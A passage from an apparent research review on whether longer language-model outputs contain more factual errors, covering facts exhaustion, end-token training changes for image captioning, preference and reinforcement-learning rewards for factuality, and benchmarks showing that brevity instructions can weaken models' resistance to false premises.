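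The precision of the later text barely changed as the section before it grew. After a section on early life, precision was 92.50% when that section had 100 words and 92.26% when it had about 400. After a section on personal life, precision rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%, as that section grew from about 150 words to 450. At these lengths, the amount of earlier text does not explain why long biographies are less accurate.

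Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, reached a different result on tasks with a single correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices. Software can check every number in such an answer exactly, so there is no fallible checker. Their study covers more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. By changing parts of the earlier text, they identified two separate causes of later errors:

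- Errors in the answer so far made later errors more likely. The correctness of the whole earlier text mattered more than that of the most recent part.
- A longer answer so far also reduced accuracy, but only up to a limit.

Multiplying matrices does not depend on remembered facts, so running out of them cannot explain the decline with length on these tasks. However, the tasks are very different from writing biographies. The model has to calculate each number exactly and put it in the right place, whereas a sentence about someone's career depends little on the paragraph about their childhood.

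### Running out of reliable facts

Zhao and colleagues favour a third explanation, facts exhaustion. On this view, a model uses its most reliable knowledge in a short answer and has to add less certain details to fill a long one.

They tested it by comparing answers of the same total length. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote about 400 words on one topic, such as a person's early life, and another 400 on a second topic, such as their career. In the other condition, each answer contained about 200 words on each topic, and they requested it twice, swapping the order of the topics. Both conditions therefore produced about 400 words on each topic in total.

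Precision was higher when each answer covered two topics instead of one. For early life and career, it was 88.27% with two topics and 86.02% with one. For early life and personal life, it was 85.35% with two and 82.49% with one.

Every answer had about 400 words, so length alone cannot explain the difference. The answers differed in how much the model had to write about each topic in one answer. Doubling that amount lowered precision by more than the 1.7 points lost by extending a general biography from 200 to 500 words. This fits facts exhaustion, because a model should run out of facts sooner on a narrow topic.

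The test is still indirect. It shows that precision falls as a model writes more about one topic, but not that the model knew the added details less well or stated the best-known ones first. Two other explanations would produce the same result:

- The word count may push the model to invent details instead of repeating itself or stopping early, even if it has more reliable facts available.
- The added details may be true but harder to find, so that the checker wrongly marks more of them as unsupported.

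A more direct test is to ask a model about each of its statements separately and see whether it is less sure of the later ones. Tu and colleagues did something close to this when they turned each statement into a question with a proposed answer and asked the model whether that answer was true, false or "none of the above". The Self-Known score is the share of supported statements that the model judges correct, and the Self-Unknown score is the share of unsupported ones that it judges incorrect.

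The results only partly support facts exhaustion. When "none of the above" was added as an option, ChatGPT often rejected supported statements it had previously accepted. It did so more often for statements from later in the text, which suggests it was less certain of them. But for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and three other models, the two scores changed little between the start and the end of a biography. Even the strongest models had Self-Known scores of only about 50%, so this measure may be too crude to detect a gradual loss of certainty.

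Tu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro relevant Wikipedia passages. The models then made far fewer unsupported statements, as one would expect if missing knowledge causes errors. Unsupported statements still became more common later in the text. Tu and colleagues suspect error propagation, but the models could also have run out of useful material in the passages.

Facts exhaustion is therefore the best-supported explanation for the errors in GPT-4o's longer biographies, though nobody has observed it directly. Zhao and colleagues call it the primary cause, which goes somewhat further than the evidence.

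### Is later text always less accurate?

The error rate does not always rise with length. For Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large, Tu and colleagues found little difference in precision between the beginning and end of a biography, although the number of unsupported statements grew considerably. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found a similar pattern in fiction, where the errors were contradictions within the story rather than false claims about the world. Their number grew roughly in proportion to length, which suggests a fairly steady rate.

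Zhao and colleagues also cite a study of image descriptions, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023), as evidence that longer texts need not contain more errors. However, the study reports that invented objects cluster near the end of descriptions of any length.

The most extensive evidence that accuracy falls as an answer goes on comes from Chakrabarti, who tested 11 open models from three families. The table shows the Qwen3 models' results on LongFact++, a set of prompts for long factual answers. The rate at the end is calculated from the starting rate and the relative rise.

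| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

In the table, the largest model has the lowest error rate at both the start and the end of an answer, and its rate at the end is lower than the 1.7-billion-parameter model's at the start. The table therefore doesn't support Chakrabarti's broad conclusion that larger models are less reliable, which is based on their error rates growing by a larger percentage during an answer. The largest model's percentage increase is large partly because its starting rate is so low. Measured in percentage points, the increase doesn't grow steadily with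 model size.

The table shows that accuracy fell as an answer went on in models of every size, and by far more than in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The two results are not directly comparable, because the table measures accuracy by position within an answer, while Zhao and colleagues compared average accuracy across answers of different lengths. The models and checking methods also differ.

### Reasoning models and detailed answers

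Reasoning models write at length before they answer, but this has not reliably made their factual writing more accurate. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length. Averaged over six tests, the share of unsupported statements was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B than for Qwen2.5-32B. Chen and colleagues suspect that training focused on mathematics and code caused this, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of writing more.

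They then used reinforcement learning to improve factual accuracy. When they rewarded precision alone, the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. Adding a reward for the number of supported statements created a different problem. Asked who Leon Wildes is, a model wrote that he is an immigration lawyer and then listed many true facts about immigration law. Their final reward therefore had three parts:

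reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

F is the number of supported statements and T is the number of all statements, so the first part is close to precision. The second part rewards detail, but each additional supported statement adds less than the one before. B is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise, so the third part discourages irrelevant facts. λ and μ are the weights on the last two parts.

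Training with this reward raised precision by an average of 23.1 points across the six tests and increased the number of supported statements in the answers by 23%. A model can therefore become both more accurate and more detailed. The trained model's accuracy may still decline over the course of an answer, making its long answers less accurate than its short ones.

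## Does making a model stop sooner reduce its errors?

Making a model stop sooner usually reduces the number of false statements it writes, but also removes some true ones. It works best when the model stops after using up the information in its input and what it can reliably recall. Some training methods instead make models write more with fewer errors. An instruction to be brief can cause errors when a question contains a false premise.

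The most direct test is to change the stop probability and count the errors. Yue and colleagues did this in 2024 with models that describe images. Errors in image descriptions are fairly easy to count because an object is either in the picture or not.

### Captions with more detail than the model can see

The experiments mainly used LLaVA-1.5, an open model that combines a language model with an image encoder. To produce the detailed captions in its training data, a language model rewrote notes from several people or specialised vision programs as long paragraphs. These captions can mention details that LLaVA cannot make out, such as a small clock on a distant wall. Training on them teaches LLaVA to name things it cannot see, and to keep writing after it has described everything it can see. In the second half of a training run on such data, the probability LLaVA gave to the end token at the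 true end of a caption fell.

To find out what the stop probability depends on, the team first calculated saliency scores. In a transformer, an attention weight sets how much one token draws on an earlier one. The saliency of that connection is

|A × ∂L/∂A|

where A is the attention weight and L is the loss on the next token. The score is high if the weight is large and a small change in it would noticeably affect the prediction. For an ordinary word near the end of a caption, the current sentence mattered about as much as all the earlier sentences together. For the end token, the earlier sentences mattered much more. This suggests that the stop probability depends on the caption as a whole, but not which property of the caption matters.

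They then changed the image or hid part of the text, while keeping the caption the same length:

- Adding noise to the image, which left less to describe, raised the stop probability.
- Placing a second, unrelated image beside the first lowered it.
- Replacing the image with an unrelated one also lowered it.
- Hiding the first 30 tokens of the caption from the model lowered it.

The stop probability evidently tracks how completely the caption covers what the model can detect in the image. It rose steadily over the course of a caption, which would also happen if the model only counted tokens, but counting cannot explain why changing the image affected it.

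### Removing the downward push

Ordinary training raises the end token's score where a caption ends and lowers it everywhere else. If a caption continues past what the model can see, this lowers the stop probability at the very point where the model ought to stop. Yue and colleagues removed the downward push by leaving the end token out of the softmax wherever the caption continues. The probability of the correct next token y becomes

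p(y) = exp(zᵧ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where z is a token's score and the sum covers every token j except the end token. At the end of the caption, the loss is the usual one.

The end token's score does not appear in this formula, so the formula's derivative with respect to that score is zero wherever the caption continues. The only remaining training signal for that score raises it, at positions where a caption ends.

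Fully minimizing this loss would make a model stop far too early. If 30 of 1,000 captions end in a certain context, the loss raises the stop probability for those 30 but doesn't lower it for the other 970, so the probability rises towards 1 instead of settling at 0.03. Masking the end token has the opposite effect, training a model never to stop. In practice, the team took models that were already trained and gave them only one more pass through the data, and the stop probability of LLaVA-1.5 7B rose and then levelled off.

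They also tried an equal mix of the new loss and the ordinary one, which halves the downward push. The mix is equivalent to doubling the end token's weight, a milder version of what Wu and colleagues did with X-ray reports. They used it to train an older LLaVA model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, for three passes through the data. Its captions averaged 42.7 in length, compared with 57.8 after the same training with the ordinary loss and 36.1 with the new one.

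### Fewer invented objects

The main test used 500 photographs and counted an object as invented if it was not in the photograph's reference data. Recall is the share of real objects that the caption mentioned. Each cell gives the result before and after training with the new loss. The first model was trained on the full set of 150,000 instruction examples, and the others on 23,000 detailed captions.

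| Model | Average length | Captions with an invented object | Share of mentioned objects that were invented | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 100.6 → 76.2 | 50.0% → 36.8% | 15.4% → 11.3% | 77.1% → 74.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 100.9 → 85.1 | 47.2% → 36.8% | 13.0% → 11.4% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| LLaVA 7B | 57.8 → 39.9 | 35.4% → 27.0% | 13.8% → 13.2% | 64.8% → 57.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 7B | 87.2 → 62.2 | 38.0% → 27.0% | 11.1% → 9.8% | 66.3% → 66.6% |

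For LLaVA-1.5 7B, captions became about a quarter shorter, and the share of invented objects also fell by about a quarter. The older LLaVA model improved almost entirely because its captions were shorter. Its share of invented objects hardly changed, and its recall fell by nearly eight points.

When the team gave LLaVA-1.5 7B the same extra training with the ordinary loss, its error rates fluctuated around their original level, so the extra training alone did not cause the drop in errors.

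The omitted text was much less accurate than the rest. The retrained LLaVA-1.5 7B left out 367 objects that the original had mentioned, and 263 of them (72%) were invented. Only 15% of all the original model's object mentions were invented, so random omissions would have included far fewer invented objects.

Two simpler methods did worse than the new loss. One cut every caption to a fixed percentage of its words, and the other raised the end token's score as the caption got longer. Both reduced invented objects, but they either removed fewer of them or lost more recall. A fixed cut removes the same share of every caption, whether or not the removed words are accurate. Its partial success is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that invented objects cluster near the end of captions.

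The new loss helped because the models wrote less about things they could not detect in the image. Their ability to recognize objects did not improve. On POPE, a test made up of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 85.9 before and 86.0 after. These are small models from 2023, and the team ran each experiment only once.

### Which captions make a model run on

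Yue and colleagues also tried removing harmful captions from the training data without changing the loss. They used a trained model to estimate how strongly each caption would raise the stop probability at the caption's end and how strongly it would lower that probability before the end. They then trained the older LLaVA model on different selections of captions.

| Examples removed | Average length of training text | Average length of output | Captions with an invented object | Recall |
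|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178.3 | 57.8 | 35.4% | 64.8% |
| The fifth with the most downward push | 168.2 | 45.5 | 27.0% | 58.9% |
| A random fifth | 178.2 | 68.9 | 35.5% | 61.9% |
| The fifth with the most upward push | 176.8 | 100.6 | 46.6% | 68.6% |

The second and fourth selections differ by only 5% in the length of their training text, but one model's output was more than twice as long as the other's. An example's effect on the stop probability therefore matters more than its length. Removing a random fifth of the training data changed the output length by 11, so small differences in this table may be due to chance.

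### Captions that end too soon

The reverse test is to make models that stop too early write more. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva did this with three models that had learned from short captions and wrote only about ten words per image. For each of many images, they had the model write a caption, then trained it to give the end token a lower probability at the point where it had stopped. The training did not reward good content.

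| Model | Average length | Recall | Share of mentioned objects that were invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | 11.6 → 34.3 | 48.6% → 60.8% | 2.5% → 6.2% |
| BLIP-2 T5 | 10.1 → 43.6 | 43.8% → 60.8% | 2.4% → 7.3% |
| PaliGemma | 10.3 → 23.4 | 54.9% → 57.9% | 3.8% → 4.3% |

Much of the added detail was correct and useful. A separate program picked the right picture out of 1,000 street scenes 49% to 59% of the time with the longer captions, compared with 27% to 30% with the originals. But the share of invented objects rose for every model, and it tripled for BLIP-2 T5.

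From these figures, we can roughly estimate that between 13% and 19% of the extra objects the three models mentioned were invented. The true share may be lower, because a real object counts as invented if the short reference captions leave it out. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, 72% of the objects that disappeared were invented. So lengthening a ten-word caption added mostly real objects, while shortening a 100-word caption removed mostly invented ones. The two studies used different models, but the difference is large.

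The method used to lengthen captions also matters. Blocking the end token during decoding produced captions about as long as those from the retrained models, but they were repetitive and disjointed. One consisted of two captions for the same picture followed by a fragment of web code. A model judge rated the coherence of the blocked versions between 1.3 and 2.2 out of 5, compared with 2.9 to 3.6 for the original captions. After retraining, two of the models stayed close to their original coherence, and the new details appeared throughout the caption instead of only at the end.

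### Preference training and false claims

Preference training provides a similar test for text, because it lengthens answers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers, then applied DPO using the model's own judgments of which answers best followed instructions. They counted the true and false statements in its answers to three sets of factual requests, before and after DPO.

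| Requests | Change in length | True statements | False statements | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | +22% | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% |
| Alpaca Fact | +64% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% |
| FAVA | +69% | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% |

The number of false statements rose on all three sets, but precision fell slightly on two and rose on the third. The trained model made more errors mostly because it made more statements.

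Lin and colleagues then used DPO to train the model on pairs in which the preferred answer was the more accurate one. Its answers on Alpaca Fact were 23% longer than before but contained 34% fewer false statements. On FAVA, they were 21% longer and contained 38% fewer false statements. The longer answers also contained fewer checkable statements, so a longer text does not always make more claims.

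An earlier experiment in the same paper points to a cause other than length. The team had a smaller Llama 2 model write biographies with and without retrieved documents. Precision was 55.4% with the documents and 39.1% without them. Yet when the team used the biographies written with documents as the preferred answers in DPO and the unaided ones as the rejected answers, the model's precision fell to 23.5%. When both answers in each pair were the model's own unaided work, ranked by accuracy, its precision rose to 41.6%. This is probably because the first kind of training rewards a model for stating facts it does not know, so it learns to make similar statements without the knowledge behind them. Yue and colleagues explain over-detailed captions in much the same way.

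The full FLAME method therefore uses the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples for factual requests, and adds preference pairs ranked by accuracy. On Alpaca Fact, the resulting model made 24.1 true and 25.5 false statements per answer, compared with 16.7 and 29.0 for the ordinary fine-tuned model. A model judge rated its answers about as highly as those from standard preference training. The method also made length depend on the subject. When asked about a little-known actress, Marianne McAndrew, the FLAME model wrote a fairly short biography, while the model from standard preference training wrote a detailed one with many errors. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, both models wrote detailed and mostly correct answers.

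### More statements and fewer errors

Chen and colleagues separate the amount of content from the number of errors more clearly in their reinforcement learning experiments. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of their reward and counted the statements in its answers. They also measured its win rate against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Reward | Supported statements | Unsupported statements | Precision | Win rate |
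|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and judge's preference | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three parts, low weight on detail | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three parts, high weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

The version in the last row made 34% more statements than the original model and 23% fewer unsupported ones, so training can increase the number of statements without increasing errors. Among the trained versions, however, more detail still brought more unsupported statements, and the high weight on detail also made the answers less relevant. The training also taught all of these models to reason before answering, which may explain some of the gain in accuracy.

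Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy and length are easy to confuse in preference data. Removing false statements from an answer shortens it, so the more accurate answer in a pair tends to be the shorter one, and DPO can then train the model to write less rather than to be accurate. To prevent this, they used only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 10%.

A reward for accuracy alone can still remove a great deal of useful content. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each training question eight times, checked the statements against Wikipedia and kept the supported ones as a checklist. One part of their reward measured how much of the checklist a new answer covered, and another estimated how truthful its statements were. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia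 articles, the results were:

| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 55.2% | 68.1% |

The truthfulness reward nearly halved recall, while the combined reward improved both measures. The reward weights determine how much detail a user gives up for accuracy.

*Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to let users choose what share of its facts should be correct. The training examples are answers with the least certain details removed, wherever in the text they occur. When asked for complete accuracy, the trained model gave fully verified answers only 23.6% of the time, but the comparison methods never did.

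### When a short answer is a wrong one

A question with a false premise needs a correction, which takes more words than answering as if the premise were true. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 17 models and questions based on satirical news articles in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. The plan did not exist, but one model named Italy and described a secret agreement between the Italian and French governments.

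Some prompts contained a neutral instruction or none, and others told the model to answer briefly or "in a few words". Three models judged, by majority vote, whether each answer had presented the satire as fact. When told to be brief, 11 of the 17 models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, became significantly less resistant to misinformation, by up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant difference.

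Phare comes from Giskard, a company that sells testing for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding faults. Its paper gives the prompts and statistical tests, and the questions are public. One weakness is that each model gave about 446 brief answers and 430 ordinary ones, which suggests that the two groups of questions were not identical. If the questions with brief instructions were harder, that would have lowered every model's scores. Six models showed no significant difference, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

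In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the results, Dora (2025) suggests that they arose because rebuttals need to be longer. This is plausible but untested, and a model can reject a false premise in a few words, such as "No such plan exists." Another explanation is that an instruction to answer in a few words may lead the model to supply a name or a number, because that is what short answers usually contain.

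Zhang and colleagues' snowballing experiments and Lamparth and colleagues' test of a length penalty also suggest that too little text can cause errors. Neither study tested brevity instructions on false premises, so neither confirms Phare's result.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared instructions to answer questions from supplied documents in one short sentence, normally or in detail. On 50 questions, the one-sentence answers scored higher for faithfulness to the documents than the detailed ones, but the order reversed after a statistical correction for length. This reversal is hard to interpret because the instructions caused the differences in length, so correcting for length also removes much of the instructions' effect.

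Newer models have not clearly become better at rejecting false premises. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, Berenstein (2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted hallucination little or no better than models from the same companies about 18 months older. Reasoning models were better at refuting a false claim when a user stated it openly, but no better when a question assumed it. Berenstein gives no new figures for the effect of brief instructions.

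Developers have good reasons to want short output, because it costs less and arrives sooner. Besides written instructions and token limits, some can now use a dedicated setting, such as the one OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, which has low, medium and high levels of verbosity. Phare's comparison predates that setting and used only written instructions, so a low setting could have a smaller or larger effect on how models handle false premises. A token limit is cruder, because it cuts the text off without changing what the model writes before the cutoff. If the model first accepts a false premise and corrects it later, the limit can remove the correction and leave the error.
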